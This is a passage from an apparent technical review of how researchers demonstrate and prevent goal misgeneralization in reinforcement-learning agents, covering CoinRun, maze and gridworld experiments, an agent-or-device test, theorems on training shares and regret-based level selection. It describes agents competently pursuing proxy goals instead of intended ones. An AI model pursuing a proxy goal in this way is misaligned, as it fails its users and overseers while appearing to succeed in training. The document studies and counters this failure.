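These experiments are less immediately persuasive evidence that goal misgeneralization exists than CoinRun. An agent that jumps against a wall with the coin in plain view behind it is clearly doing something wrong. An agent with too many shields looks much less strange, and showing that it has too many requires a comparison with agents trained on longer episodes. A sceptic can also say that it has learned the intended goal, but imperfectly.

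That reply is hard to rule out for a single agent, but it doesn't explain why the errors all go in one direction. A merely unskilled agent might miss both apples and shields. The agents trained on 25 steps collected too many shields, the item that had been most useful during their training. The agent in keys and chests likewise collected too many keys, though the possible confusion about its inventory weakens that case.

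Return alone is a poor measure of such a bias, since collecting seven useless keys might lower it by only 1%. The number of surplus keys the agent collects before the last chest is a better measure. In a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent pursuing only chests would take few or no surplus keys, apart from those on its way, while one pursuing every key would take all seven. Barnett's two hand-written programs would show these extremes in a particular maze.

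The graded cases avoid one objection to CoinRun, that nothing in its training levels distinguishes the coin from the end of the level. In Monster Gridworld, even the short episodes rewarded the agents for apples and never for shields. Many real tasks also have useful subgoals like shields and keys, so such failures could plausibly arise without anyone designing them.

The loss isn't always proportional to the strength of an agent's preference for a subgoal. An agent that takes a few unnecessary keys loses a little time, but the agent in Tree Gridworld could lose almost all its future reward through only a moderate preference for cutting down the last few trees.

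## Checking that the agent kept its skills and pursues the proxy

An agent that can no longer navigate may score as low on the test as one that navigates competently to the wrong place, so a low score alone doesn't establish goal misgeneralization. The experimenter also has to show that the agent kept its skills when conditions changed and is using them to pursue the proxy.

### Three requirements and a condition

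Shah and colleagues set three requirements for their examples. The model must behave well in training and badly in a zero-shot test, where it faces new conditions without further learning. It must have clear skills that it visibly keeps in the test. Finally, the experimenter must be able to attribute a goal to the model in the test, which requires some non-trivial task on which it scores close to the best possible.

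"Non-trivial" matters because any behaviour is perfect for some task if the experimenter can choose the task afterwards. For example, the agent that saw its world upside down got stuck near the top of the map, which would count as success if the task were to stay there. Reaching the far end of an unfamiliar CoinRun level is a better candidate for a non-trivial task, since a policy without the right skills would often die on the way. The shield-collecting agents meet the third requirement only loosely. They fell somewhere between preferring apples and preferring shields, and Shah and colleagues list their goal as collecting both.

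Shah and colleagues also require the model to be capable of the intended goal in the test setting, meaning that it could be tuned to do the task well there quickly compared with learning the task from scratch.

This condition rules out some misleading cases. Suppose the experimenter moves the coin to a high ledge that the agent can reach only with a kind of jump it never needed in training. The agent runs past the coin and finishes the level. It has scored badly, kept its old skills and reached the proxy, but an agent that pursued only the coin might have scored no better.

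To check the condition, the experimenter can copy the trained agent and train the copy briefly on levels with moved coins, for perhaps 2 million steps after an original 200 million. For comparison, the experimenter trains a fresh network for the same 2 million steps. If the copy soon collects nearly every coin while the fresh network still falls into the first chasm, the original agent was capable of the intended goal. The experimenter needs to keep the original unchanged for zero-shot tests, because the copy has now trained on moved coins. Shah and colleagues set no threshold for "quick", and they call their definition of capability provisional.

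*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a related method that needs no tuning. Everitt and others first measure an agent's capabilities in controlled environments and work out the best it could do with them. They then compare this with what the agent actually does, which indicates how much it tends to use its capabilities for the task.

### Scoring the agent on the proxy

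Abdel Sadek and colleagues score each agent on both the intended goal and the proxy. They also test it on levels like those used in training, to see whether it learned the task. In the corner maze and the maze with a dish, every training method produced agents that did well on these levels. On the levels that separate the goals, the proxy score was high when the intended score was low, and vice versa.

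The keys-and-chests environment has no obvious proxy reward, so the average number of keys in the agent's inventory served as the measure instead. The test levels have at most three chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys has taken some that it can't use.

Proxy scores need a baseline for how often the agent reaches the proxy by accident, just as coin scores need the invisible-coin baseline. A mouse looking for cheese will seldom visit the corner of a maze by accident, because the shortest route between two other cells passes through the corner only if walls block the alternative or two routes are equally short. It is more likely to run into a dish by accident, since a dish can easily lie in the middle of a corridor that the mouse needs. Accidents can also lower the proxy score, because a mouse on its way to the corner may run over the cheese, which ends the episode before the mouse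 arrives.

An average score also doesn't show where the agent fails. For the corner maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built 122 levels with the same walls and starting cell, varying only the position of the cheese, and coloured each cell by the agent's return when the cheese was there. An agent that always runs to the corner should do well when the cheese is on its route and badly almost everywhere else. Agents trained by better methods got the cheese in more positions, but some still failed at isolated ones.

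### The agent-or-device test

These scores only test a proxy that the experimenter has already thought of. Langosco and colleagues wanted a more general definition, so they borrowed a calculation from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between predicting a system from the laws of physics, as we do with a falling stone, and predicting it from what it seems to believe and want, as we usually do with an animal. In the calculation, an *agent* is a system described by the reward function it pursues, and a *device* is one described by a fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs.

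Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what the system observed and did. The probability of τ under each kind of explanation is an average over all the explanations of that kind:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

Here R ranges over possible reward functions and d over possible fixed rules. The weights η_agt and η_dev are priors, which state how plausible each reward function or rule was before anyone saw the trajectory. If agents and devices are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

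P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

Langosco and colleagues say a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average over its test trajectories. The same quantities can be used to infer which goal the policy pursues, because the probability of each reward function R after seeing τ is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R). Unlike Shah and colleagues' definition, this one doesn't require the policy to be capable of the intended goal.

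Suppose a mouse takes 20 steps through a maze with 100 equally plausible goal cells, and every step is the single best move towards one of them. Orseau and colleagues allow for agents that make mistakes at some unknown rate, and average over all rates from 0 to 1. A faultless walk of T steps towards a given goal then has a probability of 1/(T + 1). Under the agent explanation, the mouse's walk therefore has a probability of about 1/21 × 1/100, or 0.00048.

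The competing device chooses its move using only what is in the cell ahead and which way it last moved. Suppose the mouse always has an open cell ahead and only ever moves up or right. After moving up, it goes straight five times and turns five times, and it does the same after moving right. No fixed rule based on those two facts predicts this well, and the moves have a probability of about 0.0000000002 under the device explanation. The agent explanation is more than two million times as probable. But if the mouse walks straight down a corridor for 20 steps and stops at the end, the rule "keep going" predicts every move. The moves then have a probability of 0.00056 under the device explanation, and the probability that the mouse is an agent is only about 46%.

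### What the gridworld results show

Orseau ran the calculation for Langosco and colleagues in a 20-by-20 gridworld. Hand-written rules imitating different kinds of policy generated the trajectories, without any trained network. In the in-distribution case, the policy takes the shortest path to a goal in its usual place. The misgeneralizing policy takes the shortest path to the usual place after the goal has moved. The robust policy takes the shortest path to the goal wherever it is. The last policy has memorized one path from a fixed start. When it starts elsewhere, it moves at random for 50 steps unless it reaches the memorized path, which it then follows to the end.

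| Policy | −log p_agt(τ) | −log p_dev(τ) | P(agent given τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A lower number in the middle columns means a better explanation. For the misgeneralizing policy, the agent explanation leads by about 16, which makes it roughly eight million times as probable. For the capability failure, the device explanation leads by about 3. (A gap of exactly 3 would give 0.047 instead of 0.0674, but the two entries are rounded.)

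Neither explanation fits the capability failure well. Fifty moves chosen at random from four directions have a probability of (1/4)⁵⁰, whose negative natural logarithm is 69.3, so the best available device fits little better than pure chance. The calculation separates purposeful movement from random wandering, as Langosco and colleagues intended. But the table includes no skilled device, such as a mouse that follows walls, so it doesn't show how well the test would distinguish a goal from a good set of reflexes.

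The method is also hard to apply to a game like CoinRun. The experimenter needs a sensible prior over the agent's possible goals and must work out how an agent would behave under each one. In a gridworld, a short program can do this for every cell. In CoinRun, the experimenter might have to train a new agent for each candidate reward, at about 30 GPU hours each, and would still have to calculate the probability of the observed trajectory. Langosco and colleagues call this intractable, and add that the method doesn't naturally fit systems of several agents. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds, and uses a method that examines the policy's internals to attempt more complex environments.

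### A reflex or a goal

The CoinRun agent's network has no memory and responds only to the current image, so in one sense the agent only has reflexes. A sceptic may object that it has no goal, because it has just learned to press right and to jump when something is in the way, and calling this a goal suggests that the agent plans.

An example from Orseau and colleagues answers much of the objection by showing that a purely reactive system can still be easiest to predict from a goal. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a policy network that plays at a high level even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the temperature is too low" and "keep the temperature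 near the setting" are about equally simple.

The objection is stronger when the behaviour is simple, as with the mouse in the straight corridor. An agent that runs right across flat ground provides almost no evidence of a goal. The evidence is better when the agent has to act in different ways to reach the same end. In the corner maze, a mouse heading for the upper right corner must sometimes go down or left to get around a wall, which a reflex of moving up and right wouldn't produce. Brown and Young's agents also chose consistently between objects they had never seen, which is hard to explain as a response learned for each object.

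The two descriptions can also lead to different predictions. If the experimenter blocks the usual way to the corner and leaves a longer one open, a mouse that pursues the corner should find the longer way, while one that follows a fixed set of turns should get stuck. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that the agent pursues the corner is well supported only for mazes like the ones already tried.

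Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement only shows how well a particular formal model fits the system. The result in the corridor example does depend on which rules the experimenter counts as devices, and on there being 100 possible goals instead of 10. But a demonstration of goal misgeneralization only needs to compare how well different explanations predict behavior. If "go to the corner" predicts where the mouse goes in new mazes, and both "go to the cheese" and "wander about" predict it badly, then the designer has a problem whether or not the mouse has a goal in some deeper sense.

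### The wall that the agent could walk through

Even a clear failure can be consistent with several proxies. To find out whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the end wall or just moving right, Langosco and colleagues built levels where the end wall looked the same but the agent could walk through it. An agent attracted to the wall should stop there or come back after passing it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and continued right.

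The agent passed through the wall all 114 times, so the true rate of stopping is unlikely to be above about 2.6%. The test is also well designed because the wall looks as it did in training, so the agent sees nothing unfamiliar that could confuse it until it has passed through. The result is strong evidence that the wall isn't the agent's goal. It doesn't distinguish "move right" from "move away from the start", because both are the same direction in these levels.

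Langosco and colleagues found that the critic was indifferent to the coin by giving it 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. They also calculated which pixels influenced the estimates most. The end wall had at least as much influence as the coin, although they allow that the coin might still matter somewhat.

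In a typical episode with the passable wall, the critic's value estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lies in training. The actor kept moving the agent through the wall, away from the position the critic valued most. The actor and critic had therefore learned different proxies, even though they were trained together on the same rewards. An experimenter who inspected only the critic would have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall.

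Distinguishing proxies has no natural stopping point. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that goes for cheese wants that particular piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. More tests can narrow this down, but one can always add another detail to the goal and ask whether the mouse cares about that too. Most demonstrations need only describe the proxy as precisely as their tests allow. For example, the CoinRun evidence supports the description "the agent moves right and doesn't stop at the wall."

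### Making the agent pay for a detour

An agent may pursue several things at once, and watching where it ends up won't always reveal this. A detour test places one candidate goal off the agent's normal route, so that reaching it requires a longer path. If the agent repeatedly takes the detour, but doesn't take it when the object is missing, it must be attracted to that object. The experimenter can then move the object nearer or further away to look for the distance at which the agent stops taking the detour.

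The detour has to be long enough to noticeably reduce the value of the reward. With a discount factor of 0.999, 20 extra steps reduce that value by only about 2%. If a mouse values the corner at 1 and the cheese at 0.9, plans perfectly, and can have only one of them, it should be willing to walk about 105 extra steps to reach the corner. A short detour can therefore show that the agent is attracted to an object, but gives little evidence of how strongly. Making the agent give up one object to get the other, as in the maze with a dish, is a clearer test of which it prefers.

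### Four kinds of test level

The experimenter can combine these checks by testing the agent in levels with only the goal, only the proxy, both in different places, and neither. The maze with a dish suits this plan because both objects are easy to remove. The four levels in each set should have the same walls and starting cell, so that any difference in behaviour comes from the objects.

| Test level | Agent pursues cheese | Agent pursues the dish | Agent likes both, but the dish more | Agent has lost its skills |
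|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese only | Gets the cheese | Gets it only by accident | Gets the cheese | Gets it only by accident |
| Dish only | Gets it only by accident | Gets the dish | Gets the dish | Gets it only by accident |
| Both, apart | Gets the cheese | Gets the dish | Usually gets the dish | Gets either only by accident |
| Neither | No usual destination | No usual destination | No usual destination | No usual destination |

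The usual test of goal misgeneralization is a level with both cheese and the dish, but an agent that goes to the dish there may be ignoring the cheese or only slightly preferring the dish. A level with only cheese distinguishes the two cases. If the agent goes straight to the cheese when there is no dish, it learned something about the intended goal but ranked the proxy above it, which is a different failure from never having learned about cheese.

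Some agents won't match any column. An agent might do well when the cheese is on the dish, as in training, but wander in all four kinds of test level. It may have learned to look for the cheese and dish together, or the unfamiliar images may have broken its skills. Briefly tuning the agent on separated objects, again using a copy, would help show whether it still has those skills.

The level with neither object can't measure the pursuit of cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard use an empty maze to warn of this problem. When there is no cheese, every route is equally good for getting it, so a random walk is indistinguishable from perfect pursuit. But the empty level can reveal a third proxy. If the mouse still heads for the same corner every time, neither the cheese nor the dish explains its behaviour. The level also shows how often the mouse crosses the cells where the objects would have been, which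 gives the rate at which it would reach them by chance in the other three levels.

A proxy is harder to remove when it is a place or a direction than when it is an object such as a dish. Every CoinRun level has a right-hand side, for example, so instead of removing it, the experimenter can start the agent against the right-hand wall with the coin visible to its left. The agent can't move any further right, so it should fetch the coin if it has any interest in it.

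### Reporting what happened

Langosco and colleagues tested their agents zero-shot in every experiment except the one that deliberately mixed moved coins into training. An experimenter can easily break the zero-shot condition by accident when choosing which parameters to keep. In their version of CoinRun, Shah and colleagues evaluated each agent periodically during training and kept the parameters with the best average reward. If an experimenter does this on levels with moved coins, the test conditions influence which agent is selected, so the selection should use only training levels.

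Results should be reported for each seed as well as on average. If ten agents reach the corner half the time overall, each agent may go there about half the time, or five may always go there and five never, and these are very different findings about what training produces. Shah and colleagues drop the best and worst of ten agents, which treats both ends alike but removes the runs that would show most about the spread.

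Videos make the failure easy to understand, but researchers can easily pick unrepresentative ones. On the project's website, Shah and colleagues label their CoinRun and Monster Gridworld videos "cherry-picked" and provide randomly selected ones alongside, so readers can see both the clearest case and the usual one. For the agent that follows other bots around coloured spheres, even the featured videos are randomly selected.

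Readers also need to know how many designs failed before one worked. On the forum page *All of Maximilian Kaufmann's Comments + Replies*, Kaufmann asked the researchers whether their examples took much "coaxing". Rohin Shah replied from memory and warned that some details were probably wrong. He said the agent with the spheres needed none, because the researchers found that failure in an existing system, but Monster Gridworld needed quite a lot. At first the agent ran away from the monsters and ignored the shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster. In another version, the agent never learned to plan its routes well.

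Tree Gridworld began as an endless version of the game with shields. The researchers couldn't find a learning method that worked in it, and eventually removed the shields. They also tried ideas that never reached the paper. For example, they suspected that a language model that had learned to summarize news would invent facts when summarizing essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but overall its behaviour seemed strange rather than competently directed at a goal.

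Most of these adjustments gave the agent a reason to learn the necessary skills, which is a legitimate part of building the experiment. But leaving attempts out of the report can make the failure look more common than it is, and trying many designs can produce a convincing result by luck. If each of 20 designs has a 5% chance of looking convincing by luck, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. The experimenter should therefore rerun the final design with new seeds and report that run.

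A prediction made before the test is stronger still. Cold Takes' *appendices without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative ai* describes one such procedure. The experimenter first shows that a model has a capability, such as recognizing red, then describes a training procedure that should encourage its use, such as rewarding the model for approaching red objects. The experimenter then predicts that the model will do some other specific thing, such as approach purple objects, and runs the test. The writer expects most people to think such results would be very hard to produce. Barnett's forecast for keys and chests came close to this standard because he published it before anyone had trained the agent.

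## How many distinguishing levels in training prevent the failure

In CoinRun and the corner maze, the goal and the proxy agree on every training level. Real training data with millions of situations will probably include a few where they conflict, and those few might be enough to teach the agent the right goal. If so, goal misgeneralization would occur only when the correlation is perfect, which would make it rare in practice. An experimenter can test this by training agents with different shares of distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy can reduce reward.

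Varying the share of distinguishing levels in training also strengthens the original demonstration. If the failure fades as the share rises and nothing else changes, the correlation between the intended goal and its proxy must have caused it. Agents trained only on distinguishing levels show how well the network can do on the test, which helps to determine whether other agents fail because they learned the wrong goal or because the test is too hard.

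### Moving some of the coins and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, changing only the percentage of training levels that had the coin in a random place. When just 2% of levels did, the agents ran past the coin to the end of the level far less often at test, and higher percentages reduced this further.

Two percent of 100,000 levels is about 2,000, and running right still collects the coin in many of them. The standard agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested picked up 59% of randomly placed coins. At that rate, randomizing the coin's position in 2% of levels would make an agent that always ran right miss the coin in only about 0.8% of all its training levels. CoinRun agents evidently need little contrary evidence, but nobody has shown how little, because 2% was the smallest nonzero share the experiment tested.

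Shah and colleagues varied the range of positions instead. In their version of CoinRun, agents that trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it, including near the start. The program placed training coins at 80%, 90% or 100% of the level's length, so about two-thirds of them were away from the end, but never far from it.

Preventing the failure in the maze took more variation in training. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the agents did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since the corner no longer perfectly predicted the cheese's location.

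The amount of reward an agent loses by pursuing the proxy may explain the difference. If the cheese is always within a few cells of the corner, a mouse can go to the corner first and then look around. With a discount factor of 0.999, ten wasted steps reduce its discounted reward by only about 1%. In CoinRun, an agent that jumps over a coin and gets stuck against the wall loses the whole reward. The experimenter should therefore calculate how much reward the proxy-following agent loses in each level where the goals differ, as well as count those levels.

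These repairs were easy because the researchers already knew the proxy. They moved the coin because they suspected its position mattered. Longer episodes fixed Monster Gridworld because the original agents had hardly ever been in a world without monsters. For the agent that followed other bots around coloured spheres, the developers suggested training with a wider range of bots. Shah and colleagues point out that it is hard to anticipate every relevant kind of diversity before deployment, and that people often fail to do this even for image classifiers.

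### Shares from 0.001% to 10%

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied much smaller shares of distinguishing levels in their three gridworlds: cheese in the corner, cheese on a dish, and keys and chests. For each, they wrote one program that generates non-distinguishing levels and another that generates mostly distinguishing ones. During training, each new level came from the second program with probability α and from the first otherwise. They varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested every agent on levels from the second program.

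The ordinary training method, domain randomization, draws a fresh batch of levels from the same fixed distribution for each round of training. With it, agents in the corner maze and in keys and chests misgeneralized until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the training levels. In the maze with the dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this.

The agents trained on many more distinguishing levels than a reader might expect from these percentages. Each round ran 256 copies of the environment for 128 steps each, so 200 million steps took about 6,100 rounds. If each copy received one new level per round, an agent in either cheese maze trained on about 1.6 million levels.

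| Share of distinguishing levels | Average number per round | Number in all of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.003 | 16 |
| 0.1% | 0.26 | 1,600 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 16,000 |
| 10% | 26 | 160,000 |

When distinguishing levels made up 1% of training, the mouse in the corner maze still learned the wrong goal of going to the corner, after roughly 16,000 such levels, most of which contradicted that goal. A typical round had two or three distinguishing levels and more than 250 where going to the corner worked perfectly.

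Longer training helped a little when Abdel Sadek and colleagues continued domain randomization in the maze with the dish to 1.5 billion steps. With 0.1% distinguishing levels, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after the first 200 million steps, but the extra training helped less and less at lower shares.

Another version of the corner experiment confined the displaced cheese to a square around the corner. Agents trained by domain randomization did badly on cheese elsewhere in the maze, whatever the size of the square. Unlike in the earlier experiment with a growing region, most training levels here still had the cheese exactly in the corner.

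### How little the wrong goal costs in training

A small share of distinguishing levels may not prevent the failure, because an agent that always goes right loses little on average. In the corridor with cells 0 to 10, the agent starts at cell 5. The coin is at cell 2 in a share α of the training levels and at cell 10 in the rest. The best policy earns 0.656 when the coin is on the right and 0.81 when it is on the left. An agent that always goes right also earns 0.656 when the coin is on the right but nothing when it is on the left, so it earns 0.81α less than the best policy on average.

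| Share with the coin at cell 2 | Best average return | Return of always going right | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.656 | 0.655 | 0.0008 |
| 2% | 0.659 | 0.643 | 0.0162 |
| 10% | 0.671 | 0.590 | 0.081 |
| 50% | 0.733 | 0.328 | 0.405 |

At a 2% share, an agent that always goes right loses only 0.0162 of the best return of 0.659, or about 2.5%. Someone watching the training score would probably think the agent had almost finished learning. At 10%, the loss is 0.081 of 0.671, or about 12%, which is harder to overlook.

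The first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues generalizes this example. Real training never finds exactly the best policy, so they assume that it finds some policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best. Returns lie between 0 and 1. As before, a share α of training levels and a larger share β of test levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. If α ≤ ε, the theorem states, there is a policy that

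- is within ε of the best average return in training,
- pursues the proxy perfectly at test, and
- falls short of the best average return at test by more than βC.

The proof constructs this policy. In every level, the policy does whatever is best for the proxy, and in distinguishing levels it does so in a way that loses more than C. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels, because there every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. In a distinguishing level it can lose at most 1, the largest possible return. So

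training loss ≤ α × 1 + (1 − α) × 0 = α ≤ ε,

test loss > β × C + (1 − β) × 0 = βC.

In the corridor, with α and ε both at 0.02, a policy that always goes right is close enough to the best policy to pass training. If every test level has the coin at cell 2, the same policy loses 0.81.

The theorem shows that training may produce such a policy, not that it will. Many other policies are also within the tolerance, including the perfect one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they are characterizing the possibility of the failure and not modelling inductive bias. An actual algorithm learns from individual levels rather than picking at random among policies with good averages, so a few levels with large losses could still change the agent's behaviour if it sometimes tries going left and finds the coin.

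The theorem also doesn't imply that the agent is safe once α exceeds ε. A policy within the tolerance can still have an average regret of up to ε/α on the distinguishing levels in training. For example, if ε is 0.05 and α is 10%, an agent that goes right 60% of the time when the coin is on the left has an average regret of 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.049 across all training levels, so training may still produce it. The failure should therefore fade gradually as α increases in a sweep, and "threshold" only roughly describes where it becomes small.

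### Why CoinRun needed so few levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that 2% distinguishing levels in training was enough to prevent the failure in CoinRun, while two of their own environments needed 10%. The comparison is loose, because Langosco and colleagues report a great improvement at 2% rather than complete prevention, with larger shares helping more. But the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

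For keys and chests, the wrong goal's small effect on return probably explains much of it. In the earlier example with objects five steps apart, collecting all ten keys before the last chest lowered the return by only about 1%. If a tenth of the training levels are like that, taking every key lowers the agent's average return by about 0.1%. The loss is greater in levels where the agent runs out of time, but it is still much harder to detect than a lost coin.

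The corner maze needs another explanation, because a mouse that waits in the corner gets no reward when the cheese is elsewhere. The reason may be that the mouse has more to learn. A CoinRun agent already runs past most of the coins, so it can earn more reward by slightly changing its jumps when a coin is near. The mouse has to plan a different route from the start, often in the opposite direction. When the cheese is nearly always in one cell, the mouse also has little reason to use the part of its input that shows where the cheese is. In the maze with the dish, the cheese moves from level to level even when it is always on the dish, so the mouse already has to look for an object. Correcting its goal only requires it to look for a different one. This would fit the dish maze's lower threshold of about 1%, but nobody has tested the explanation.

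The form of the input affects the threshold. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues represented the dish with only one input grid instead of the usual six, domain randomization was fairly robust even with a small share of distinguishing levels. Adding grids made domain randomization much more likely to fail. The 1% threshold therefore applies to a dish that the researchers had deliberately made conspicuous.

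The two groups also trained their agents differently. The learning rate was 0.0005 in CoinRun and 0.00005 in the gridworlds, and the gridworld training set a tighter limit on how much each update could change the policy. If this left the gridworld agents further from the best policy at the end of training, they would need a larger share of distinguishing levels. The CoinRun agents also trained on a fixed set of 100,000 levels, so they saw the same moved coins repeatedly.

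No experiment has varied these differences between the two games one at a time, so neither 2% nor 10% can serve as a general rule, and an experimenter has to run the sweep in each new environment. Spacing the shares by factors of ten, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did, covers a wide range with few training runs. The results should include the agent's score on the proxy, since a low return at an intermediate share could also come from an agent that wavers between the goals.

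### Judging a policy by its worst levels

An average gives rare failures little weight, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose judging a policy by its worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible return. They imagine an adversary that examines the policy and chooses the distribution of levels that makes the policy's average regret greatest. Training should make that regret as small as possible, an objective called minimax expected regret.

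Their second theorem states that every policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return at test. The share of distinguishing levels in training does not appear in it. Write G(π, Λ) for the average regret of policy π on a distribution of levels Λ. The proof is a short chain:

G(π, test) ≤ max_Λ G(π, Λ) ≤ min_ρ max_Λ G(ρ, Λ) + ε = ε.

The first step holds because the adversary could have chosen the test distribution. The second holds because π's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible. The final step holds because the agent can see the whole level, so some policy acts optimally in every level and has zero regret.

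In the corridor, always going right has a worst-case regret of 0.81, whether the coin is on the left in half of the training levels or in one in a million. To keep worst-case regret within a tolerance of 0.05, an agent can go right and stay there at most about 6% of the time when the coin is at cell 2.

The guarantee depends on several idealizations. If the adversary finds levels whose regret is only within η of the maximum, the bound weakens from ε to ε + η. It also weakens if the agent cannot see the whole level, because some regret is then unavoidable. Once the agent has reduced its worst-case regret to this unavoidable amount, training gives it no incentive to improve on easier levels where it could do better. The adversary can also choose only among the levels that exist in the simulator, so it cannot expose the failure if none of them separates the goals.

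Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that letting the adversary pick the levels with the lowest return doesn't work, because the return is lowest in levels that nobody can solve. In the corner maze, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 18% of the ordinary training levels. The adversary filled its collection with these impossible levels, up to about 80% for most training distributions, and the resulting agents did badly even on ordinary levels. Regret avoids this problem because it is always zero in an impossible level.

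### Finding rare levels by their regret

No practical method can search every level for the greatest regret, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two existing methods that approximate the search. Both keep a collection of 4,096 levels. Robust prioritized level replay draws new levels from the ordinary training distribution, lets the agent play them without learning, and estimates the agent's regret in each. High-regret levels then replace low-regret ones in the collection. In other rounds, the agent trains on levels from the collection and the method updates the regret estimates for those levels.

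If the mouse always runs to the corner, a level with the cheese in the corner has little regret and soon drops out of training. A level with the cheese elsewhere has high regret, so it stays, and the mouse trains on it repeatedly until it learns to get the cheese. The regret then falls and other levels take its place. The designer doesn't have to know that the corner is the proxy, or even that a proxy exists.

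The second method, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of the levels it trains on. In the main experiments, it made 12 random changes to each copy, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting cell. None of the changes moved the cheese into or out of the corner. A copy of a distinguishing level therefore nearly always separated the goals too, and ACCEL could make many similar levels from one rare find.

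Both methods increased the share of distinguishing levels in almost every setting. In the corner maze, agents trained by either method generalized correctly at a share of 1%, where domain randomization failed. ACCEL worked at every share above zero, down to 0.001%, in all three environments if it could calculate regret exactly. The methods take roughly twice as long to run because the agent plays extra levels to assess them. The extra running time doesn't explain their advantage, at least in the maze with the dish, where domain randomization for 1.5 billion steps was still less effective than most of the regret-based methods after 200 million.

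When the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, the two methods had nothing to amplify. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then let ACCEL move the cheese anywhere as its last change to each copied level, and the agents generalized correctly even with a 0% share of distinguishing levels. In another variant, the last change usually put the cheese back in the corner, matching how often it was there in the original training distribution. This variant could not multiply the rare distinguishing levels as easily, and it did worse than the main version.

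The impressive result at 0% depends on someone having decided that the cheese should be movable. That choice is obvious in a maze, but much less so where nobody suspects that a feature matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the agent can train in distinguishing levels once the method has found them, but outside a simulator a designer may not be able to rerun and edit situations. If the reward is wrong in unusual levels, a method that selects them will train the agent on the errors.

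### When regret estimates mislead

Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible return. In the mazes, a program can compute it by finding the shortest path to the cheese. If a designer could compute the best return for a harder task, they could often solve the task without training an agent. A practical alternative is to estimate regret in each level by subtracting the current agent's average return from the highest return any agent has achieved there during training.

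This estimate can miss the levels that matter. Suppose an agent in the corridor has always gone right. With the coin at cell 2, its highest and current returns are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0, the same as on an impossible level, although its true regret is 0.81. If the agent once wanders left and reaches the coin after five steps, it earns 0.656, and the estimate rises to nearly that amount. The method therefore depends on the agent occasionally succeeding by accident.

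Such accidents were common enough for the estimate to work fairly well in the two cheese mazes, but not in keys and chests. A level with ten keys and only three chests offers few chances of a lucky high score, while one with ten chests offers many. The estimates therefore seem to have favoured levels with many chests, which are the non-distinguishing ones. ACCEL ended up less robust than domain randomization, apparently because it filled its collection with copies of these levels. It had succeeded in the same environment with exact regret.

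Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate agent to estimate the best return, or using the critic's predictions. Either could help if it reveals a better strategy than the current agent's. But a second agent with the same inductive biases might also run right and miss the better strategy.

### Learning from changed levels without rewards

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the CoinRun agent without giving it any reward information in the changed levels. Their ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) agent first trains in the usual way, with the coin always at the end. It then explores 50 levels with moved coins, mainly by going right, and saves the images from its first 50 steps.

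The algorithm compares these images with situations from the original training that did or didn't bring a reward. It produces two hypotheses about what the reward was for, one for the right-hand end and the other for the coin. Both fit the original levels, but they disagree about the new ones. A person can then choose the correct hypothesis by looking at one typical image for each. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

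| Policy | Levels where it got the moved coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues also show the ACE agent turning back for the coin in a level where the standard agent keeps jumping against the wall. This is better evidence of a changed goal than the percentages, which may partly reflect the ACE agent's chance to adapt to the new levels. To separate adaptation from a changed goal, one could train a copy for the same 100,000 steps on the hypothesis about the right-hand end and count the coins it collects.

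The paper says that the agent uses no new reward information, but this is more accurate for the 65.42% version than for the 71.70% version, which relies on a person's choice. That choice is only one bit, but it settles the question that the original rewards left open. Even the 71.70% version missed more than a quarter of the coins, and the paper doesn't report how many it missed because the agent died.

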